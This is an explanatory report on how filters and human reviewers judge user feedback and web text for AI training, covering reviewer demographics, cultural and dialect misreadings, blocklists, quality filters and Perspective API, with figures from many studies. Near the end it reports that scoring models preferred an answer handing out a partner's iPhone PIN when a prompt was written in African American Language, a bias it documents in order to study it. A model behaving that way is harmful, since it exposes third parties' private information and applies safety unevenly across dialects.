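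Some of these effects may be flukes. When the researchers split D3CODE's reviewers into two similar halves and analysed each, only about half of the effects appeared in both. But their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it will also miss some real ones.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that averages can hide group differences. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men don't, while the reverse is true of a second comment. Averaging each group's ratings across both comments cancels the differences. They instead tested each comment separately to see whether dividing its reviewers by a trait explained their disagreement better than dividing them at random. Dividing by gender or by race consistently did across four datasets, including DICES.

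They estimate that this takes no more than about 20 reviewers per comment. That is far fewer than the 160 on each side in the earlier example, because the test combines evidence from a whole dataset instead of measuring the gap on one text. In the two datasets with only five or six reviewers per comment, some splits in opinion didn't match any possible grouping of the people who took part.

These results suggest that a developer would gain more from finding the texts on which groups disagree than from balancing every panel. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on reviewers' disagreements, supports this. It reports that reviewers' backgrounds matter mainly in socially charged tasks and don't consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Matching reviewers to groups would probably do little to help them judge whether a user's correction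 to a date is right.

### The case for matched panels

A reviewer from the group concerned may notice a coded insult that a whole panel of outsiders would miss, or recognise that a phrase outsiders would take for abuse is harmless. Fairness is another reason to include such reviewers, since the people a text might hurt, or whose speech a filter might remove, have a stake in the decision.

Hiring a diverse workforce isn't enough to achieve this. If 10% of reviewers belong to a group and software assigns texts at random, 73% of three-person panels will have no one from that group. A single group member on a panel also has limited influence. In the example, replacing one of three general reviewers with a group member raises the chance of removal from 22% to 28%, and replacing two raises it to 35%.

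The developer would have to send relevant texts to panels with several group members. Maurer and colleagues, for example, recommend having many women of different backgrounds label texts with slurs against women. Many paid reviewers are willing to share their backgrounds. When Pei and Jurgens gave reviewers an optional questionnaire after the task, over 95% filled it in.

### Objections to matching

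Matching can turn into stereotyping if a developer assumes that a person thinks what their group thinks on average, a mistake called the *ecological fallacy*. In the example, 55% of the group don't find the text offensive, so a developer who expects a group member to object will be wrong more often than right.

Using language models in place of group members carries the same risk. In one test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese reviewer would find a post about a historically sensitive topic offensive, although most reviewers did not. Its reasoning related the post to the reviewer's background. But the same method also produced the suggestion that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence, which the researchers describe as a possible stereotype.

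Another objection is that group members often disagree, especially about slurs that some of them have *reclaimed* and use among themselves with pride or affection. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities, mainly through AI research networks. For each of three slurs, six to nine people from the community it targets judged whether a moderation system should report each of 100 posts as hate speech if the post's author also belonged to that community.

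The reviewers' agreement was only 0.17 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. One reviewer took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels.

The study was small, and its reviewers had no training and saw only the text of each post. More context might have produced more agreement. Still, the study is a serious problem for the idea that ingroup labels are a gold standard. Two of its authors had also worked on ModelCitizens. Three group members may reach a different verdict from the next three, so the developer should record how they voted, not just the majority label.

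The last objection is the burden on the reviewers. Of the 54 people who signed up for the slur study, 21 finished. Some of the others may have left for reasons other than the content, but one reviewer who stayed was uncomfortable judging posts that also targeted groups they didn't belong to. Suvarna and colleagues gave their reviewers content warnings and a guide to mental health resources, and paid them at least $16 an hour.

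Matching reviewers to the group an item concerns also concentrates the work on fewer people. Suppose 10,000 of a million feedback items concern one group, and 5 of a developer's 100 reviewers belong to it. If each item needs three one-minute judgements, the work takes 500 hours, or five hours per reviewer when everyone shares it equally. If only group members do it, each spends 100 hours reading text about their own group, some of it abusive. Spence and DeMarco's survey linked daily exposure to distressing material with worse mental health, so matching may harm these reviewers even if it improves the labels.

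### Training may matter more than background

The largest difference in DICES may be between specialists and everyone else. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority vote of their diverse reviewers with labels from in-house safety experts. Of the 350 conversations, the two differed on 34%, with the experts saying "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% and the reverse in 4%. Each conversation had about 100 reviewers, so random variation in the majority vote can't explain much of the disagreement.

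The experts weren't necessarily right. They write the guidelines for safety reviews, so they presumably applied the company's policy more closely, while the other reviewers may have judged more as ordinary users would. A majority vote also hides a large minority who thought a conversation unsafe. Still, a developer who balances reviewers by race, age and gender but doesn't train them may leave a bigger source of disagreement in place.

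A sensible compromise is to measure the gap before deciding which texts need matched panels. Having thirty ingroup and thirty outgroup reviewers judge each of 200 texts about a group would take 200 hours at a minute per judgement. At least 100 different people on each side should share the work, so that a few strict reviewers can't dominate the result. The developer could then use matched panels only for the kinds of text on which the two sides clearly differ, and ask for volunteers to serve on them. *Jury learning* software uses such judgements to predict how a panel of any chosen make-up would vote, which could reduce how much abuse group members have to read.

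## Why is cultural content misread, by people and by classifiers?

Matching reviewers to a group helps only if they understand the text, and a shared language doesn't guarantee that. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *qar'a*, an Arabic word for a pumpkin in Tunisia and a bottle of water in Algeria. Confusing those meanings is harmless, but people can misread insults in the same way. The rest of the conversation sometimes makes the meaning clear, and a reviewer from the right country usually knows it at once. A better model could learn both meanings, but it would still need some clue to where the writer lives, which the developer may have removed by stripping user details from the feedback.

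People in the Maghreb (here Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) also mix languages within a sentence, and often write Arabic in Latin letters and digits. This script is called Arabizi, which can be spelled "3rabizi". Local reviewers can read it, but the datasets used to build moderation software contain too few examples. A filter trained to flag disguised spellings such as "k1ll" might also misclassify Arabizi as evasion. Showing the filter more of the conversation wouldn't help much, since the rest is probably in the same mixture. The main remedy is to train a model on text written the way people in the region write.

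Some references are harmless in one place and hostile in another. Content creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people say in prayer and to express joy, but some also associate with terrorism. The rest of the comment would often show which meaning was intended. Outsiders can also miss hostility. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of posts that people in five countries judged. One is a racist joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Most reviewers in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the US called it hateful, but most South African reviewers did not. A reader who has never heard of Harlem sees only a silly joke about trees, so avoiding this mistake requires local knowledge,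 from a person or a model.

Sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement between countries in CREHate. Two of the researchers assigned the reasons by reading 400 disputed posts, and their initial agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.56). One of the divisive posts reads, "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" It could be mockery or friendly teasing, and the thread it came from might show which. A local reviewer helps most when the joke is about local affairs. Quotation is easier to judge. One user wrote that "All immigrants are criminals" is hate speech, which made the purpose clear in the same sentence. A model that reads whole sentences should therefore do better than a blocklist on such posts, and the reviewer's nationality matters little.

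### Reclaimed slurs

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, the caption explained that the user had been abused with one of the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta removed the post as hate speech, but the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, overturned the removal. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) notes that Meta's policy had an exception covering the post.

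A similar case came up in 2026, after Meta removed a Brazilian post that celebrated lesbian visibility with photographs of older couples. Herron-Wheeler (2026) reports in *Meta’s Systematic Failure in Moderating LGBTQ+ Self-Expression* that the Board saw the removal as one of a series of "repeated errors". According to the news site Gay Sonoma, Meta's reviewers focused on one picture instead of the whole post, and that picture didn't contain the slur.

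In both cases the post itself showed what the writer meant. Context helps only if reviewers have time to read it and the filter receives the whole item. Using reviewers from the community might not solve the problem, because the group members in Chance and colleagues' study of slurs agreed so little with one another. That disagreement would also leave a better model without a clear target to learn. The writer's own explanation is often the best evidence, though a hostile writer could fake one.

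The Oversight Board also held that Meta must check how its enforcement affects particular marginalised groups, not just how well it works overall. Filters for training feedback need the same check, because a filter could remove every reclaimed slur with little effect on its overall accuracy.

### The same English text in different countries

CREHate also measures how much nationality affects judgments of hate speech. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older, mostly American dataset and collected 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. For each post, five people from each of those countries and five from the US decided whether it was hateful, and each country's majority set its label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

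Most of this disagreement would have happened without any national differences. When the researchers ignored nationality and drew random groups of five from each post's reviewers, two groups reached the same verdict about 81% of the time, compared with an average of 78.8% for two countries. National differences therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Some of Singapore's disagreement with other countries may be due to recruitment, because its reviewers came from a crowdsourcing service that no other country used.

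The *D3CODE* dataset (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers much more of the world, with 4,309 people in 21 countries rating the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Half the comments were chosen at random, favouring those that earlier reviewers had disagreed on, and 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. People disagreed even more about the comments that mentioned these groups than about those chosen for earlier disagreement.

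These divisions don't simply separate the West from everyone else. For example, most reviewers in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, but most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. One such split is weak evidence, because each region had only three reviewers. Even if half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight regions would split four against four 27% of the time by chance.

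Agreement over the whole dataset is better evidence. People in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another 1.36 times as much as with outsiders, and North Americans 1.31 times as much. People in the Chinese cultural region agreed with outsiders as much as with one another (a ratio of 1.00). Agreement was low in all these cases, at most 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This fits the finding that a reviewer's background explains little of any single judgement.

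Reviewers could also say that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, and those elsewhere 2–4% of the time. Americans probably didn't find English comments harder to understand than Egyptians or Brazilians did, so reviewers in the other regions may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. If they were, some of their labels are guesses.

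### Reviewers assigned to dialects they don't speak

Platforms make misreading more likely by treating all speakers of a language as interchangeable. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, compares moderation in four languages. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

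| Language | How companies assign reviewers |
|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Arabic speakers review posts from any Arab country, so a Tunisian may judge posts from the Gulf |
| Kiswahili | Contractors hire mostly Kenyans and few Tanzanians, partly to avoid visa rules, and also give them English posts from the US, UK and Canada |
| Tamil | Some reviewers see posts that software has translated into English, without learning the original language |
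| Quechua | A few speakers cover very different varieties of Quechua, as well as Spanish posts from across South America |

The written policies cause problems too. Former Quechua moderators worked from a policy that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms it listed meant nothing in Quechua. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators had no rule for removing them.

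Moderators also had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. One Arabic moderator told Elswah that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Contractors test new moderators on dialects, but moderators described the tests as easy.

The accounts from moderators and company staff are good evidence of how companies assign work, because they draw on experience, but they don't show how many mistakes result. In the survey, 41% of users said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, ranging from 22% of Kiswahili users to 58% of Tamil users. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, but the survey didn't measure how many.

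JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators review posts from their own country, and its users seem happier with the results. This approach may be difficult for a large platform to copy, since JamiiForums has only three million users, but it would be easier for a developer that reviews only a sample of its feedback.

The same mistakes can get into automated filters, because contract moderators increasingly label data for them. Researchers in the Maghreb told Elswah that companies have text in local dialects labeled by people who don't speak them. A developer that sends all its "Arabic" feedback to one contractor would have the same problem. Elswah recommends that moderators judge only their own dialects. A "not my dialect" button would be a simple first step, but people whose pay depends on speed may not press it, and the D3CODE reviewers may have been guessing even without that pressure.

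### Cultural errors that LLM judges miss

Suppose a chatbot writes a story set in Bangladesh in which the characters meet in a coffee shop, and a user replies that it should be a roadside tea stall. An LLM judge that doesn't detect the cultural error may treat the correction as a matter of taste. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges detect such errors in chatbot-written text. It doesn't test them on user feedback, but a judge needs the same cultural knowledge to recognise that the user's correction is right.

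Three models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two LLMs separately marked the cultural and linguistic mistakes in each text. Native speakers then checked the marks, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 errors that every checker accepted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten LLM judges in the main test. It found 55% of the listed errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were on the list, for an F1 of 0.51. The 46% precision is probably a little low, because the list leaves out debatable errors that a judge might reasonably flag.

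Judges did best on language mistakes and facts they could check. They had more trouble with associations, as when an Indonesian story presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell but local readers connect it with funerals. They did worst when a text left out something local readers would consider essential. The six best judges found only 19–31% of these omissions.

People overlook errors too. The native speakers marked an average of 2.26 errors per text, but the final list has about seven per text, which means that an LLM spotted many of them first and people then confirmed them. No LLM judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves, so people and LLMs seem to miss different errors.

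Better instructions helped only a little. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 definitions and examples of each type of error, its recall rose from 34% to 39%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%. Naming the country in the prompt may do even less. When Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, it matched Singaporean reviewers' labels 74.7% of the time with a general prompt and 73.3% when asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore. Newer models may respond better, but if a model never learned the relevant local knowledge, the prompt has to include it.

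### Safe but inappropriate

A user sends a chatbot a photograph of a clock and asks, "Should I gift this?" Saying yes puts nobody in danger, but giving a clock is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. If the photograph shows an e-cigarette and the user asks whether to pack it for Singapore, saying yes could get the user into legal trouble. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) therefore has reviewers judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

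Their benchmark has 6,448 prompts in eight languages for Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote the prompts, and local reviewers judged a sample of answers from three models. Separate labels would also help with filtering feedback, because a developer could remove dangerous advice but keep a remark that is merely tactless in one country, with a note naming the country.

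Automating these judgements is difficult. The researchers built a judge that combines several LLMs and uses another to break ties. When it assessed models that rarely gave bad answers, it missed 61–68% of the violations that people had found. A filter for mostly harmless feedback could have the same problem, because violations there would also be rare.

Local reviewers don't always agree either. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different teams judged the two sets, so the language may not be the cause.

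### Gaps between languages

*Pluralis* also compares languages, but it tests three chatbots that read images, not moderation filters. Another LLM checked the chatbots' answers for broken grammar and inaccuracies, such as misidentifying the picture.

| Place | Ungrammatical, English | Ungrammatical, other local languages | Inaccurate, English | Inaccurate, other local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
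| India | 1.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 43.9% |
| Singapore | 0.7% | 20.4% | 21.4% | 36.9% |
| South Korea | 1.7% | 18.2% | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| Pakistan | 0% | 28.6% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
| Bangladesh | 0% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 36.1% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 0.6% | 26.8% | 26.3% |

A model that writes a language badly probably reads it badly too, so a filter built on such a model might do worse in Urdu than in English. But the gap varies by model. On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, one model scored 0.95 for cultural appropriateness in Bengali and 0.33 in English, while another scored 0.05 in Bengali and 0.23 in English. Each score seems to come from only about 20 prompts, and the automated judge that produced the scores may also be worse at spotting problems in Bengali.

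Models also seem to judge tone better for some countries than for others, even in English. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 48 conversations, asking them to choose the reply that best suited each of eight countries. Their choices were acceptable to local people 64% of the time for the US and the Netherlands, but 49% of the time for India. The ranking is rough because only three people per country defined what was acceptable. Still, a model that misjudges politeness in India could mistake a normal Indian message for a rude one.

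These results don't show a moderation filter's error rate in any particular language, so developers would have to measure it on their own feedback.

### When a local norm demeans people

A local reviewer can explain what a text means but may share the prejudice it expresses. Platforms deal with this in two main ways. According to Elswah and colleagues, Meta, X and YouTube apply mostly the same rules everywhere, while TikTok adapts some rules to each region. TikTok moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but keep it if it came from Tunisia. One had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. TikTok also allowed videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania.

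The khat rule reflects a fairly ordinary difference in drug policy, but the dress rule restricts women in particular. The same approach could silence people who argue for women's or LGBTQ+ rights in a country where most people oppose them. But uniform rules can also leave people unprotected. Tamil users said platforms allowed caste-based harassment because their American policies didn't mention caste.

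Supporters of local rules argue that "global" rules are really Western ones. For example, a former Meta employee told Elswah that the company made its list of dangerous organisations by combining American, British and EU lists. Local rules can also spare moderators from approving pictures that their own communities consider immodest. Users in the Maghreb said they trusted TikTok more than Meta, but they liked TikTok's greater freedom, so this isn't strong support for local rules.

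Companies that prefer one standard say it treats users equally and makes it harder for governments to dictate what people can post, though Elswah and colleagues consider the second claim an open question. One standard is also easier to apply than regional ones. TikTok's moderators often forgot which interpretation belonged to which region.

Surveys of what people find offensive can't settle this dispute. Davani and colleagues warn that if a group tends to find more or less content offensive, that doesn't by itself justify a different policy for the group. The results also depend on which local people a company asks. Reviewers from a dominant caste may see no harm in a remark that humiliates someone from a lower one. Even *Pluralis*, which aimed to represent local views, had separate groups of Malay and Tamil reviewers in Singapore but none for the country's Chinese majority.

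Training gives developers another reason to prefer one standard. A platform can hide a video in one country and show it in another, but one model usually serves many countries. Deleting feedback to suit one country's norms changes the model for everyone.

A reasonable compromise is to let local reviewers decide what an item means and use a common standard to decide whether to remove it. For example, a developer could keep "People here would find this dress immodest" because it is useful information about a place. "Women who dress like that deserve abuse" demeans women, and the developer should remove it even if most local reviewers agree with it. The common standard would have to cover caste, and people who know the local insults would have to help write it.

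Some feedback has no words to interpret. If someone gives a thumbs-down to a story about a gay couple, neither a local reviewer nor a classifier can tell whether they objected to the couple or disliked the writing.

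## How do a filter's builders put their assumptions into it?

The people who build a filter set the common standard for removing feedback. They decide what counts as harm, which writing to treat as good, which words to ban, who labels the examples, where to set the threshold and how to test the result. Each choice can favour some people's writing over others', even if nobody intends it. Most of the evidence comes from web text and tweets, so the effects on user feedback may be larger or smaller.

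### The definition of harm

Two filters for "harmful text" can remove different things. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on English web pages and counted the mentions of well-known people that each removed. One wordlist, from the image library Shutterstock, mostly matched words about sex. Another was meant to catch hate speech, but its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which are usually harmless. The classifiers also differed. Of the 2,649 sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%.

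The definition also affects whose mentions are removed from the data. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the wordlists and classifiers removed. A developer may want to remove pornography, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but the model will train on less text about women as a result. Perspective API, set to remove only high scores, produced a smaller gap, removing 0.13% of mentions of Western women and 0.11% of mentions of Western men.

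### The reference text

A quality filter learns from examples of good text, so whoever picks the examples decides whose writing passes. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

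The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by one percentage point if home values in its area doubled, if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or if the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. But these advantages often go together, and a school with four times the home values, 34 points more graduates and 42 points more urban residents would score about seven points higher. School size and local demographics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

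Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by five. User feedback is often short and full of both words, so a filter like this may score it low.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the filter's scores tracked some other kind of quality, which the builders could have used to defend these preferences. The filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as articles from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than equally good essays about whether to travel in a group.

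Quality filters also do little to remove harmful text. A filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences they tested and at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

Changing a filter's reference text changes which pages it favors. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and ran ten filters on a page from each. If each filter kept only its top-scoring tenth of pages, one trained on pages linked from Reddit would keep 43% of those by game developers, and one trained on Wikipedia would keep 33% of those by sopranos. Home inspectors' pages did badly under both, though neither filter's builders had decided that home inspectors write worse than game developers or sopranos.

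The same study shows how an assumption about language can make a filter penalise people. Filters that keep only English pages tend to be built on the assumption that each page is in one language. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Part of the gap came from the pages' subjects, but some pages mixed English with another language, and some English text contained names the software didn't recognise as English.

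Filters didn't always favour the powerful, though. They generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations', and their scores had no significant relationship with a country's GDP.

### The blocklist

The Shutterstock list was meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It doesn't matter much there if the list is too long, since a user who sees no suggestion can still type the whole word. Google researchers then used the list to build C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, by removing every document that contained any word on it.

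Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined 100,000 of the removed documents. Software grouped them by subject, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

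The blocklist also removed documents in some varieties of English far more often than others. *African American Language* (AAL), also called African American English, is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. The blocklist removed 42% of documents that software identified as AAL and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. These figures are rough because the software often misidentifies dialects in web text.

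### The people who label

A classifier's builders can also pass on the assumptions of the people they hire. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Among tweets from the first set that were held out from training and that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The equivalent figures for "abusive" in the second set were 26.0% and 4.5%. These figures leave out any harmless AAL tweets that the crowdworkers had labelled offensive or abusive.

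The way the builders collected the tweets may have contributed. They found the first set by searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. AAL tweets therefore got into the data mainly because they contained a term that the database's contributors considered hateful, whatever the tweet's writer meant by the term.

Reviewers' attitudes affect their ratings, as does their knowledge of a dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). They were also more likely to rate AAL posts as toxic. The participants' race made a smaller difference. On average, Black participants rated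 the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, had a similar result for anti-Black posts. The correlation of −0.51 is for each person's average over several posts, so it would be weaker for single judgements. Still, it suggests that a developer could balance a team by race and end up with one-sided attitudes. Few employers would want to ask job applicants about racist beliefs, but a developer can test how applicants label a few anti-Black posts and a few harmless ones in AAL.

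### The threshold and the test set

Builders often choose a threshold by habit. According to Lucy and colleagues, the developers of two web datasets used the same English detector with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers using Perspective have often set the threshold at 0.7, while Stranisci and Hardmeier chose 0.8 because earlier work had used it.

Moving the threshold can't fix a score that is badly wrong. In an example from the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and the AAL equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95% toxic. A threshold high enough to keep the second sentence would also let through a lot of real abuse.

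The test set can then make a biased filter look good. The classifier with the 46.3% error rate on AAL tweets not labelled offensive classified 94.3% of all AAL tweets in the test correctly, compared with 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English, so by overall accuracy it was better at AAL. This happened because crowdworkers had labelled nearly all the AAL tweets in the test as offensive. The classifier was wrong on only 5.7% of AAL tweets, and those errors include 46.3% of the tweets not labelled offensive, so such tweets make up at most 12% of the AAL tweets in the test (5.7 / 46.3). A classifier that called every AAL tweet offensive would therefore have been right at least 88% of the time.

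Even when every label is correct, an overall error rate can hide a disparity, as in the earlier dialect example. Suppose this time that 5% of the million feedback items are in a minority dialect, 2% of the items in each dialect are harmful, and the filter wrongly removes 15% of the harmless items in the minority dialect.

| | Harmless items | Wrongly removed | False removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
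| Minority dialect | 49,000 | 7,350 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 931,000 | 41,650 | 4.5% |
| Total | 980,000 | 49,000 | 5% |

If *s* is the dialect's share of harmless items,

overall rate = *s* × (dialect's rate) + (1 − *s*) × (everyone else's rate).

Because *s* is only 0.05, reducing the dialect's rate from 15% to 4.5% would lower the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. The developer could get the same improvement by reducing everyone else's rate from 4.5% to 3.9%, which wouldn't help the dialect's speakers. A team that looks only at the overall rate has no reason to prefer the first change.

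If the developer can identify the dialect, a random sample of about 8,000 harmless items would contain about 400 in that dialect, enough to measure the 15% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) made the broadest test so far of how filters treat AAL. They first looked for it in 12 public collections of training text, using the same dialect detector as Dodge and colleagues. The share of documents in which it detected AAL ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in a lightly filtered successor to RedPajama. In a collection restricted to educational text, which the researchers used as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%.

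Nobody knows what share of documents to expect in AAL, because AAL speakers often use mainstream English when they write for the web. But filtering can clearly reduce that share. C4 is available with and without its blocklist applied, and the published counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the documents identified as AAL, compared with 8% of all documents.

The researchers then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents that the detector had identified as AAL or as white-aligned English with at least 80% probability. The filters included a language detector, a toxicity classifier, several quality filters and some that use LLMs. Thirteen gave AAL documents lower scores on average, which would make those filters more likely to remove AAL.

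The study compared average scores without applying each developer's threshold, so it doesn't show how many documents the filters would remove. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, which may have affected their scores, because at least one common type of quality filter gives longer text higher scores.

Three of the filters didn't score AAL lower. Two of them had learned to give higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written mostly in mainstream English. But some other filters trained partly on Wikipedia did score AAL lower, so using Wikipedia as a reference doesn't reliably protect AAL. Deas and colleagues don't explain the difference.

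The detector is a more serious problem. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read a sample of the C4 documents it had labeled as AAL. They found AAL features in 45% of the documents it scored at 50–60% probability, but in only 23% of those it scored at 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The test of the filters used only documents scored above 80%, so much of its "AAL" may have been junk that a good filter should reject.

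Such a detector can also mislead a developer who uses it to check a filter. In the worked example, suppose only 45% of the items the detector picks out are really in the dialect. If the rest are ordinary items, the measured false removal rate will be about 9% instead of 15%, because the filter wrongly removes ordinary items less often. If the rest are mostly junk, the filter may look more biased than it is.

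At least one result doesn't depend on the detector. Sap and colleagues (2019) also ran a classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. On average, it put the chance that a tweet was offensive at 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is smaller than the one between tweets grouped by dialect (38.7% and 18.5%). The researchers assumed, without checking, that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average.

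Some of the removed text was no loss to AAL speakers. Of the C4 texts in which the three reviewers found AAL features, about half seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker. Many of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements or forum users exaggerating it. The reviewers judged that the blocklist had removed many texts that were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes, although about a quarter of the remaining AAL texts still did the latter. But they hardly agreed on which texts were appropriate (kappa 0.19), and their agreement on which were stereotyping was no better than chance (kappa −0.02). A developer who wants to keep real AAL and remove mockery of it therefore lacks both reliable software and a settled standard.

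Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural AAL speech over AAL tweets and hip hop lyrics. This is mildly encouraging for filtering user feedback, since chat messages are more like conversation than like lyrics.

### Dialect in models that score answers

The evidence closest to training feedback comes from scoring models, which developers train on people's preferences. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software translated the prompts and answers into African American Language (AAL) by applying grammar and spelling rules. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a model correctly preferred a refusal in the mainstream English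 version, but in the AAL version it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

Awkward translations may partly explain the models' scores. AAL speakers had rated texts translated by some of the same rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. But on 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers and translators, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, which may have affected the scores. The bias is therefore plausible but uncertain, and a developer would do better to test its own scoring model on real messages from AAL speakers.

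### Relying on one company's definition

A filter's built-in assumptions matter more when many people use the same filter. Perspective API, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been free since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Liu and colleagues also relied on its scores when they compared the messages that led to praise with those that led to complaints.

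Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to the people who labelled the training data let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the published one. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Under the broader definition, a rude but correct complaint about a chatbot's answer could easily count as toxic, although developers would probably want to keep it in the training data.

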